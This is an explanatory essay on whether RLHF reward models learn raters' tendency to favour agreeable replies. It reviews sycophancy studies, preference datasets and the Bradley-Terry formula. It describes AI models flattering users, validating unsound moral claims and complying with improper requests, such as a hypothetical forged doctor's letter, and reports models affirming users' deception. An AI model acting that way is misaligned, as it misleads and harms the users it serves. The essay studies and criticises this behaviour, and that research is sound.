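# Do Reward Models Learn Human Raters' Sympathies?

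## How does a rater's choice become a reward?

A reward model is a program that gives a numerical score to a language model's reply. Developers train it on records of which replies people preferred, then use its scores to train a language model to produce more of what those people seemed to like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who compare the replies, called raters, may be paid workers, volunteers or ordinary chatbot users. Training on their choices may pass on their habits as well as their good judgement. One suspected habit is sympathy for people in distress. If raters tend to choose replies that soothe an upset user, take the user's side or give the user what they want, a language model trained this way might learn to do the same, including when it shouldn't.

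Suppose a student tells a chatbot that her father has died, she has been crying all night, and her professor has refused to extend a deadline she missed. She calls the professor cruel and asks for a doctor's letter falsely stating that she was in hospital that week. One possible reply offers condolences, agrees that the professor is cruel and provides the letter. Another offers the same condolences, suggests that the professor may not know about the death, declines to forge the letter and drafts an honest request for more time. Both replies are kind, but only the first gives in to her request. A rater reads both and picks the first.

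### From a choice to a score

The record of a rater's decision holds only the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let raters mark how strongly they preferred one reply. They then dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so moderate and overwhelming preferences produced identical records.

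Developers then train the reward model on these pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs one number for a prompt and reply taken together, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

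Here x is the prompt, A and B are the replies, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores, called the reward gap, matters, so adding ten points to every reply's score would change nothing. A gap of zero means even odds. A gap of 0.4 in favour of A means a rater should prefer A about 60% of the time, and a gap of 1 means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average of −log σ(gap) over all pairs, where the gap is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected one's. This amounts to finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

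The formula can also convert raters' choices into scores. If six raters in ten choose the yielding reply in pairs like the student's, the best-fitting score for that reply is about 0.4 higher than for the other, because the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is 0.405. The reward gap reflects how consistently raters chose one kind of reply, so a mild preference that nearly everyone shares produces a larger gap than a strong one that divides people.

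Bai and colleagues tested this in real reward models by comparing the size of the gap between two replies' scores with how often the rater had chosen the higher-scoring reply. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the curve closely, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. If the raters lean one way, though, a well-calibrated model's scores will reproduce that lean accurately.

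The last step trains the language model itself, which at this stage is called the policy. The policy writes replies to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Left to chase the score without limit, the policy can drift into text that scores well and reads badly, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting point. Lambert gives the standard objective, which in the notation used above is:

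$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The policy is π, and π_ref is the starting model, which has normally been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example replies. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities for different replies have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A smaller β lets the policy move further to increase its reward, and a modest bias in the labels could grow at this step. The reward model scores the new replies, so no human needs to read them. It does this even for prompts the raters never saw, so whatever it learned from the grieving student may also affect the answer to a man who is furious with his landlord.

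Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the recorded pairs, without a separate reward model. It makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the baseline. An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores replies in place of a human rater. Its interpretation of the grading criteria replaces the raters' preferences, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same.

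RLHF is now one of several stages of training. In the recent recipes Lambert describes, much of the training uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Some developers finish by merging several specialised models into one. Preference training still handles style and subtle preferences that are hard to write down as rules, such as how to reply to a grieving student.

### What "sympathy" could mean

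The rater may have chosen the yielding reply for any of several reasons that could be called sympathy. The rater may feel for the student and want her to get what she is asking for. The rater may have no feeling about the student and simply enjoy warm prose. Or the feeling may come from the rater's own situation, since someone who is exhausted, or who lost a parent last year, may find the refusal harder to read than they would have on another day.

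A single recorded choice is compatible with all of these explanations, but they predict different results. If raters feel for the user, removing the father's death and the crying from the prompt, but keeping the request for the letter, should weaken the preference. If raters like warm prose, they should prefer it even when the prompt has no emotion in it, such as a question about tax forms. If the rater's own state matters, the same person should judge the same pair differently on a good day and a bad day.

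The rater may also not have had a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations happen to be prominent. They accept that raters probably have stable views when one reply is plainly better, but they worry more about ambiguous and value-laden judgements, including those about emotional support. When a rater compares replies to a student crying over her father, the student's distress is a very prominent consideration.

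What the rater rewarded is as unclear as why. The yielding reply contains three separable things:

- Acknowledgement is recognising what the user feels without taking a position on whether the user is right. Both replies do this when they offer condolences.
- Validation is telling users that their view, conduct or self-image is right or reasonable, as when the model agrees that the professor is cruel.
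- Compliance is doing what the user asks, which here means writing the false letter.

Emotional accommodation here means acknowledgement, validation or compliance in response to a user's feelings. Acknowledgement is rarely a problem, but whether validation or compliance is appropriate depends on the case. If the professor had broken the university's own bereavement rules, it would be accurate to tell the student that she had been treated unfairly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines agreement as sycophantic only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

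A rater who answers "which is better?" cannot express any of this. The vote applies to the whole reply, and the yielding reply differs from the firm one in both validation and compliance, and perhaps also in length or polish. Isolating compliance would require a third reply, in which the model agrees about the professor but refuses to write the letter. Ordinary pairs of model outputs rarely differ in only one respect.

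Raters also don't all answer the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. For the student, the actionable reply might well be the one that includes the forged letter. Checking each rater for consistency won't reveal these differences, because each may apply their own definition consistently. In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book, Lambert adds the rater's psychology and culture, and the interface, to the things that a reward model compresses into one number.

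A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples when labels are mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset contains many users who happen to be right, its labels may reward validation for sound reasons, but the model may still learn a broader association between agreeing with the user and being rewarded.

### Where the comparisons come from

Companies seldom publish the instructions they give to raters. An early exception is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, which describes a team of about 40 contractors. During training, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first when criteria clashed, for instance when a user asked for something potentially harmful. That rule would seem to favour the letter in the student's case.

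Four public datasets let outsiders examine raters' choices. They differ in whether the rater is also the user, which matters a good deal here.

HH-RLHF (HH stands for "helpful" and "harmless") is the dataset that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one to continue the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe these workers as choosing as if they had written the requests. According to Bai and colleagues, the workers had written them, but as part of a job, so a message about a dead father might come from a bereaved worker or from one who needed a topic. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but their longer instructions touched on cases like the student's. The instructions said that when a user describes a difficult personal situation, "helping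 might involve showing empathy and understanding", but that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests. These instructions support acknowledgement and count against the forged letter, but they seem to leave open whether to agree about the professor.

In the "harmless" half of HH-RLHF, by contrast, workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and picked the more harmful of the two. The researchers warned them that they might see upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the ordinary task. These labels are an obvious place to check whether raters' own distress affects their choices.

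*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a free website where real users type any prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". Users judge replies to their own requests, so if the student took her request to Arena, she would be judging the refusal of her own letter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the models' names appear only after the vote, so reputation cannot sway it. The site has no shared grading rubric because its designers thought it too difficult to hold so many people to one. Its main purpose is to rank models, and Chiang and colleagues fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes to score whole models instead of single replies.

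Community Alignment, a Meta dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to the situation of a rater looking at a stranger's problem. Paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four replies. They wrote some of the opening prompts and all the later ones, while the remaining opening prompts were fixed in advance. They also explained their choice in words for 44% of the comparisons, which gives at least a partial view of their reasons.

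The four replies were also unusual, because Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to write several at once that represented diverse values. They did this because independent samples from a language model tend to resemble one another. In their example, a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would want comfort that draws on their faith, but raters can't choose it if no reply offers it. Similarly, if every reply gives in to the student, the label can't record that the rater would have preferred a refusal.

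For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected scores instead of choices. They recruited a varied panel online and asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote the opening prompt, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display it. The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Participants had no guidelines on what makes a good reply, although afterwards they rated their favourite model on separate attributes such as factuality and fluency. Scores record the strength of a preference, which pairwise choices do not, but they are noisier.

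PRISM is an imperfect fit for the student's case. The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, which left little room for both comfort and a reasoned refusal, and none of the three conversation types focused on feelings. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited participants back two years later and added emotional wellbeing as a topic. The participants tried models trained on the original scores, and this training had made the models more sycophantic.

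| Dataset | Raters | Whose prompt? | Judgement | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | US crowdworkers, about 30 of them regulars | The rater's own, written as paid work | Better of two replies (or more harmful of two) | About 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | The rater's own | One of two replies, a tie, or both bad | About 240,000 votes by January 2024 |
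| Community Alignment | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries | Partly fixed in advance, partly the rater's own | Best of four replies | 233,319 comparisons |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries | The rater's own | A score for each reply | 68,371 scored replies |

Arena has since grown to more than 3 million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for validating replies varied across HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment, so the datasets are not interchangeable. They suspect that part of the variation comes from the role each procedure gives the rater. A voter on Arena may pick a personal favourite, whereas an annotator on a project about diverse values may judge the same two replies more impartially.

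## Do raters choose the more sympathetic reply?

Raters choose the more agreeable of two replies somewhat more often than the other. Much of this preference appears when the user is right, and it almost disappears in Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, however, it is especially strong when users are wrong about a moral or personal matter.

Researchers have studied this question by looking for what the chosen replies had in common in records of raters' choices. Their results depend on whether they measured sympathy as agreement with the user's opinions or as comforting language. In the most recent large study, researchers also assessed whether agreeing was right.

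### Agreement with opinions

The best-known early analysis is by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They drew 15,000 pairs at random from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 then compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, noting for instance that one was more truthful or less empathetic than the other. A regression estimated how much each feature mattered to the raters:

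$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are level. The weight αᵢ is how much the feature counts towards the choice. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the reward gap written as a sum of 23 contributions. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 crude features predicted the raters' choices nearly as well.

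No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though its rank varied with the set-up. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances, so the raters rewarded both agreement and accuracy, which conflict only when the user is mistaken.

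This is a correlation, and "all else equal" covers only the 23 features. If agreeable replies were also better in some way that GPT-4 did not record, the regression would wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to agreement. However, the statistical method pulled every estimate towards zero, which probably made the effects look a little smaller than they are.

Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a more direct test. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Crowdworkers compared a reply that corrected the user and explained why with a reply that agreed. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers generated 4,096 versions of each and used a reward model to pick the best. Five workers judged each pair without internet access.

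The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging a stranger's mistake, so their own pride wasn't at stake. They most likely made errors because they couldn't tell which reply was true. Raters can therefore reward sycophancy without feeling sympathy.

### Comfort is not agreement

The student asking for a forged doctor's letter has no factual misconception to correct, so cases like hers need a broader measure of sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one in *ELEPHANT* from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. They call a reply socially sycophantic when it protects the user's face too much. Their benchmark measures four ways of doing this: validating the user's emotions and perspective, giving vague advice, accepting a doubtful premise, and siding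 with the user in a moral conflict, whichever side they are on.

GPT-4o gives each reply a yes or no on the first three measures. Three human experts checked 450 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority at least 83% of the time on every measure.

On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models tested validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for human advisers. The human replies were crowdsourced and could be very brief, so they are a rough baseline, not a standard for good advice. Still, the difference is large enough to need an explanation, and preference training is an obvious possible cause.

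Cheng and colleagues applied their measures to preference datasets and concluded that the datasets reward social sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise the result as significantly higher rates of social sycophancy in preferred replies in four datasets, but with small differences. Some preference datasets also contain choices made by AI judges, so a finding about preference datasets doesn't necessarily apply to human raters.

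A more basic problem is that ELEPHANT's validation measure covers both acknowledgement and validation. In one example, a 32-year-old mother asks how to be more confident when making friends. A human suggests a mother-and-baby group, while a model begins by telling her that what she feels is completely normal. The benchmark lists the model's reply as the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues concede that affirmation may be helpful in this case and that its value depends on context, but the score is the same whether or not it helps.

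In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) mainly object that ELEPHANT can count deserved warmth as a failure, because it scores acknowledgement as a form of sycophancy. They give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply would say that the earth is round and also recognise that the humiliation hurt.

Their own benchmark scores the two things separately. One scale measures whether the model gives in or flatters, and the other measures whether it accurately acknowledges what the user has shared. They tested eight models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept up the pressure. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show how far the scales can come apart:

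| Instruction to the model | Failed on sycophancy | Failed on acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Be firm, with proportionate warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |

Asking the model to be accurate made it much less sycophantic but also much colder. Asking it to be both firm and warm removed most of the sycophancy without the coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the second prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may not work as well elsewhere, but the result still shows that a model can give in less without ignoring people's feelings.

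A rater who prefers "I'm so sorry about your father" to a reply that never mentions him shows good judgement, but ELEPHANT's validation measure would count that choice as rewarding sycophancy. The small differences ELEPHANT found in the preference data could therefore come from acknowledgement, validation or both.

If raters simply like warm prose, the replies they choose should generally sound warmer than the ones they reject. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, looked for this difference in HH-RLHF and found very little. Chosen replies contained slightly more joy and love, and rejected ones slightly more anger. But the correlation between positive sentiment and being chosen was only 0.017, so sentiment accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in choices. The correlation for polite phrases was −0.007.

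These numbers may understate the effect of tone. The chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, and both had a maximum length of 10,991. This suggests that Oprea and Bâra measured whole conversations, which are identical up to the last reply. If their tone scores covered the same text, the shared part would have hidden much of any difference between the replies.

One of the pairs they print shows another limit of measuring tone. A user says they feel much better when they get drunk. In the rejected reply, the assistant says it is glad that the user is enjoying alcohol and asks how they feel when they don't drink. In the chosen reply, it acknowledges that the user drinks to calm down under stress, and suggests deep breaths or mindfulness instead. The rater picked the reply that acknowledged the feeling and steered the user away from drinking. Both replies are friendly,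 so a measure of friendliness would not detect this difference.

### Was the agreement warranted?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed their study, published in October 2026, around the distinction that the earlier work had missed. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, as a grader. It works through each conversation in four steps:

1. It finds the claims in the user's message and labels how well supported each one is. The seven labels include valid, invalid, contested and unverifiable. The last covers personal experiences such as "My boss yelled at me today".
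2. It judges how open the user seems to disagreement, and how much harm would follow from wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting.
3. It places the reply on a seven-step scale of agreeability, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. Clarifying questions and neutral replies fall in between.
4. It compares the reply with the claim. Failing to challenge a claim that needs correcting counts as inappropriate agreement, and challenging a valid claim counts as inappropriate pushback.

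In the student's case, condolences would not count against a reply, because supportive language is a problem only when it endorses something it shouldn't. Agreeing that the professor is cruel would score high on agreeability. Drafting the forged letter could also raise that score, since the grader can treat writing a misleading document as implicitly validating the premise behind it.

To check the grader, three of the researchers labelled 299 replies for inappropriate agreement. The grader matched their majority label 92% of the time. In all 24 disagreements, it flagged a reply that most of the researchers considered acceptable, so it is stricter than they were.

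The team then graded 41,783 instances from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, keeping only conversations in which the user made at least one claim. In Community Alignment, raters chose the best of four replies, so the team compared the chosen reply with each of the others. The gap in the table below is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column excludes ties and is calculated from the published figures.

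| Dataset | Chosen reply more agreeable | Equal | Chosen reply less agreeable | Gap (points) | Raters chose the more agreeable reply, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. In Community Alignment, raters chose the single most agreeable of the four replies only 5.3% of the time, but because of ties, there often wasn't one.

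The lean had the same direction when two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the replies. Across the three graders, the gap ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, from 8.6 to 10.2 in Arena and from 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. But on individual pairs, any two graders gave the same answer about which reply was more validating, or whether the replies tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random errors of this kind tend to shrink the measured difference between chosen and rejected replies, so the real lean could be larger.

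An AI grader's idea of validation may also differ from a person's. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research for not evaluating how people perceive the replies, even though flattery is a human notion. That criticism applies to all these studies of preference data, which used models or automatic measures to judge which replies were agreeable, empathetic or warm, and never asked the original raters whether they agreed.

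### When the user is wrong

Averages can't show whether raters were rewarding good agreement or bad. For that, Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the comparisons by the kind of claim the user had made. These are some of the gaps they found, in percentage points:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
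| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In the top two rows, where the user is right, raters in all three datasets tended to choose the reply that agreed with the user. This is reassuring, because that reply is usually the better one.

The bottom row covers cases in which the user has made an unsound claim about right and wrong or about other people, and here the three datasets differ. Arena voters strongly favoured the more agreeable reply, more than they did for valid claims. HH-RLHF workers slightly favoured it, and Community Alignment raters leaned slightly against it.

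The two smaller gaps may not differ from zero. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for groups of more than 100 comparisons but don't give the size of each group here. If a group had 100 comparisons and half were ties, chance alone could move the gap by about 14 points in either direction. The Arena gap is too large to dismiss as chance.

Community Alignment's average gap was small, but the gap also varied with the type of claim users made. Among its American raters, it was +10.1 points when users made invalid factual claims and −14.2 when users made contested claims about themselves. These raters seem to have been wary of flattering people's self-image but less able, or less willing, to reward a factual correction. Both results come from fewer than 400 comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

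The division of users by openness is the most relevant to emotion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count users as having low openness if they signal that they want validation, are defensive or emotionally charged, or treat the matter as settled. For valid claims, raters leaned further towards agreement when users had low openness than when they invited criticism. The gap was 21.8 points compared with 13.4 in Arena, 19.3 compared with 13.9 in HH-RLHF, and 8.6 compared with 3.2 in Community Alignment.

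But that pattern did not hold for every kind of claim. For unverifiable claims, which would probably include the student's account of her week, the gap in Arena was much larger with low openness, at 17.2 points against 5.3. In HH-RLHF the gap was smaller with low openness, at 5.6 against 8.4, and in Community Alignment it was close to zero for both groups.

Arena voters sometimes rewarded correction. When users had made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable reply (a gap of −3.5), perhaps because these users wanted an honest opinion.

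These results don't isolate the effect of emotion. The low-openness group includes both grieving users and merely stubborn ones, and its members may have asked about different things. Isolating emotion's effect would require the same request with and without the distress, and the three datasets weren't designed for that comparison.

### Is the lean too small to matter?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. They think the problem occurs only with particular mixtures of claims, users and instructions to raters.

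The evidence suggests that raters consider whether a claim is valid, not just whether the reply agrees with it. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, they favored agreeable replies less strongly for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. In Arena, when exactly one of two replies wrongly challenged a valid claim, voters chose that reply only about 26% of the time. Part of the preference for agreeable replies is therefore a preference for not being wrongly corrected.

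The ties are weaker evidence against the simple story than they seem. A reward model can learn the value of agreement only from pairs in which one reply agrees more than the other. If both agree equally, agreement cancels out of the difference between their rewards. Ties therefore leave fewer informative examples, but they don't weaken the preference in those examples.

Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Arena chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time. If the replies were otherwise equally good, that would produce a reward gap of about 0.36, which is larger than the effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' regression.

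For inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report gaps of only 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. In most pairs, either both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did. The same calculation as before shows that when exactly one did, HH-RLHF raters chose that reply about 58% of the time, Arena voters about 55%, and Community Alignment raters about half the time.

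In HH-RLHF, raters favoured inappropriate agreement almost as strongly as agreement in general. The grader was strict, so some of the replies it flagged were probably fine, and raters may have been right to choose them. Even so, raters in these two datasets did not reliably penalise a reply for agreeing when it shouldn't have.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results make the simple account of raters' tastes less convincing. But they audited the labels without training a model on them, so their study doesn't show whether a reward model would learn the cruder rule that agreement is rewarded, or how much damage the labels could do in training.

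### Judging replies to oneself

The largest gap in the table, +23.4 points in Arena, is weak evidence of sympathy for other people because Arena voters write their own prompts. When they ask about their own quarrels and vote for the reply that takes their side, they show that they like to be told they are right.

The order of the three datasets fits this explanation. Arena voters, who had the most personal stake in the answer, leaned furthest towards agreement on invalid moral claims. HH-RLHF workers also wrote their own prompts, but as paid work, and leaned much less. Community Alignment raters, who often judged replies to prompts supplied by the researchers, leaned slightly towards disagreement. For valid factual claims, where pride matters less, the Arena and HH-RLHF results were almost identical. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the models that wrote the replies, so this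 explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

Experiments on people seeking advice suggest the same. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when the users described deception or illegal conduct. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they had been right in a conflict, and less willing to take responsibility or repair it.

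The participants nonetheless trusted and preferred the sycophantic models, whose replies made them treat other people less well. A company that trained on such ratings would therefore reward this harm as well as the comfort the replies gave. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in old labels, because the researchers could observe how the affirming advice affected the people who received it.

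This evidence still comes from users judging advice to themselves. A paid rater reading about someone else's dead father isn't defending their own conduct or trying to win a quarrel. In the closest test of such raters here, Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, strangers usually chose the correction. But those prompts were about facts and involved no one who was grieving.

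## Does it matter who the raters are?

It probably matters who the raters are, but age and gender seem to matter less than traits that demographic forms don't record. In one study, people who described themselves as highly empathetic preferred different models from people who did not. In three other studies, men and women gave nearly the same answers. Clinically trained raters seem better than lay raters at noticing when a reply takes the user's side, although they also disagree with one another. These differences between raters are lasting, whereas fatigue or a bad mood may change one rater's answers from day to day.

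### How the mix of raters changes the reward

Suppose the grieving student receives two honest replies, neither of which includes a forged letter. The first spends half its length on her father's death before it offers any advice. The second gives one line of condolence and then drafts an email to the professor. Imagine that highly empathetic raters choose the first reply 70% of the time, and less empathetic raters choose it 40% of the time. These figures are invented, but the reward gaps follow from the Bradley-Terry formula:

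| Highly empathetic raters on the panel | Votes for the more comforting reply | Reward gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | +0.85 |
| 80% | 64% | +0.58 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20% | 46% | −0.16 |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |

Each group's preferences are the same in every row, but the reward model would learn to favour comfort from the first three panels and practical help from the last two. The evenly mixed panel produces a mild preference for comfort, which neither group wants.

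When a panel is small, its mix of raters depends partly on chance. HH-RLHF had about 30 regular workers. If a company hired 30 people at random from a population split evenly between the two types, it would usually get between 10 and 20 highly empathetic ones. In the example, that variation alone could put the reward gap anywhere from about zero to 0.4, even if every worker labelled the same number of pairs.

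Asking several people about each pair doesn't help if the developers keep only the majority's answer, because a 3–2 vote is then recorded the same way as a 5–0 vote. Discarding the minority votes also makes the panel look more united than it is. With 80% highly empathetic raters, the comforting reply gets 64% of individual votes but wins about 75% of five-person votes. The reward gap therefore nearly doubles, from 0.58 to 1.09.

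### Empathetic raters

The best evidence that raters' empathy matters comes from Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*. They reanalysed human votes from an earlier project on emotional dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short yourself. In that project, about 200 people, most of them British, made more than 1,300 comparisons of replies from nine models.

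The participants had also filled in a questionnaire that measures cognitive empathy (understanding what other people feel) separately from affective empathy (sharing those feelings). Wang and colleagues split the participants at the median score, once for each kind of empathy and once for both together, and ranked the models within each group.

High-empathy and low-empathy raters disagreed most about two models. Llama-3-70B came fifth overall, but high-empathy raters consistently ranked it in the top two. Low-empathy raters ranked Qwen1.5-110B first or second. Participants called Llama-3-70B emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations, compared with 58% for Qwen1.5-110B.

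The two models' replies also differed in style. Llama-3-70B's reply described the user's feelings as valid and devoted nearly half its length to compassionate reflection before giving any guidance. Qwen1.5-110B's reply noted that the user seemed to be in a tricky situation and then gave suggestions, including sentences the user could say. Wang and colleagues conclude that people with more affective empathy tend to prefer compassionate replies, while people with less empathy tend to prefer practical ones.

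That is plausible, but the models differed in other ways too. Llama-3-70B used the fewest emotional words of all nine, so counting such words would not capture what high-empathy raters liked about it. Its answers also sounded more confident. It rarely used words like "maybe", and 56% of the verbs it placed after "I" put it in a position of authority, compared with 12.5% for Qwen1.5-110B. High-empathy raters may have liked its confidence as much as its compassion. To separate the two, researchers would need to show raters the same advice with and without the compassionate opening.

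The rankings are also less reliable than they look. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each model had about 160, or 80 in each half of the sample. With 80 votes, chance alone can move a model's win rate by about 11 percentage points in either direction, which could change its rank when several models are close. One result looks like noise. Raters with low cognitive empathy put Claude-3-Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B in their top three, while raters with low affective empathy put both near the bottom. Many people were presumably in both groups, so it would be odd for the two groups' tastes to differ so much.

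Splitting participants at the median also puts people with nearly the same score in opposite groups. Scores for affective empathy had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a five-point scale. If they followed a bell curve, roughly three in ten participants were within a quarter of a point of the median. This would tend to blur a real difference between empathetic and unempathetic people, so the true effect could be larger than the rankings suggest. The scores are also self-reported.

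The comparison between countries doesn't support the conclusion. The British participants ranked Llama-3-70B higher and Qwen1.5-110B lower than the Americans did, and Wang and colleagues explain this by calling the British more empathetic. But in their own table, the Americans averaged higher on both cognitive empathy (3.11 against 2.89) and affective empathy (3.18 against 2.94), so the less empathetic group had the preferences that the study attributes to empathy. There were only 26 Americans, who would have supplied about 20 comparisons per model, so this is only weak evidence against the conclusion.

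Even if the finding holds, it is about how much acknowledgement people like. Wang and colleagues did not test whether empathetic raters are more willing to reward validation that a user doesn't deserve, or compliance with a request like the student's. A rater who shares her grief might still prefer a response that refuses to forge the letter.

### Age, gender and country

In the same study, women scored higher than men on empathy and ranked Llama-3-70B higher than men did. If women generally score higher and empathy affects raters' choices, a panel with more women might produce warmer models. However, larger or more direct comparisons of men and women have found almost no difference.

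In *The Pursuit of Empathy* (BN, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), 116 Americans rated the empathy of chatbot replies to people with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Ratings from the 49 men and 65 women did not differ significantly for any model, and the differences were smaller than 0.05 standard deviations. Age and education mattered slightly. People over 60 gave one small model an average of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 3.51 from younger people, and participants with graduate degrees gave lower ratings to two models that tended to reply vaguely.

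This study could have missed some real disagreement. One of its quality checks was whether participants' ratings agreed with a language model's. BN and colleagues analysed only the people who passed, so anyone with unusual ideas about empathy was more likely to be left out. The participants also judged how empathetic a reply was, not whether they preferred it. A man and a woman could agree that a reply is very empathetic and still disagree about whether they'd want to receive it.

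In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked 550 raters about actions instead of wording. The raters made about 23,000 judgements on short dilemmas with two possible courses of action. In one, a manager who is terrified of layoffs asks whether to admit it to a frightened team, and 90% of raters advised hiding the fear. In dilemmas about empathy, women chose the more empathetic action 41% of the time and men 43%. Raters in the United States and England both chose it 42% of the time. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose it somewhat more often, at 47%, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups.

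Differences between men and women could cancel out in these averages. For example, women might favour the empathetic action more often than men in family disputes and less often at work. But there is no sign here that either sex favours it more often overall.

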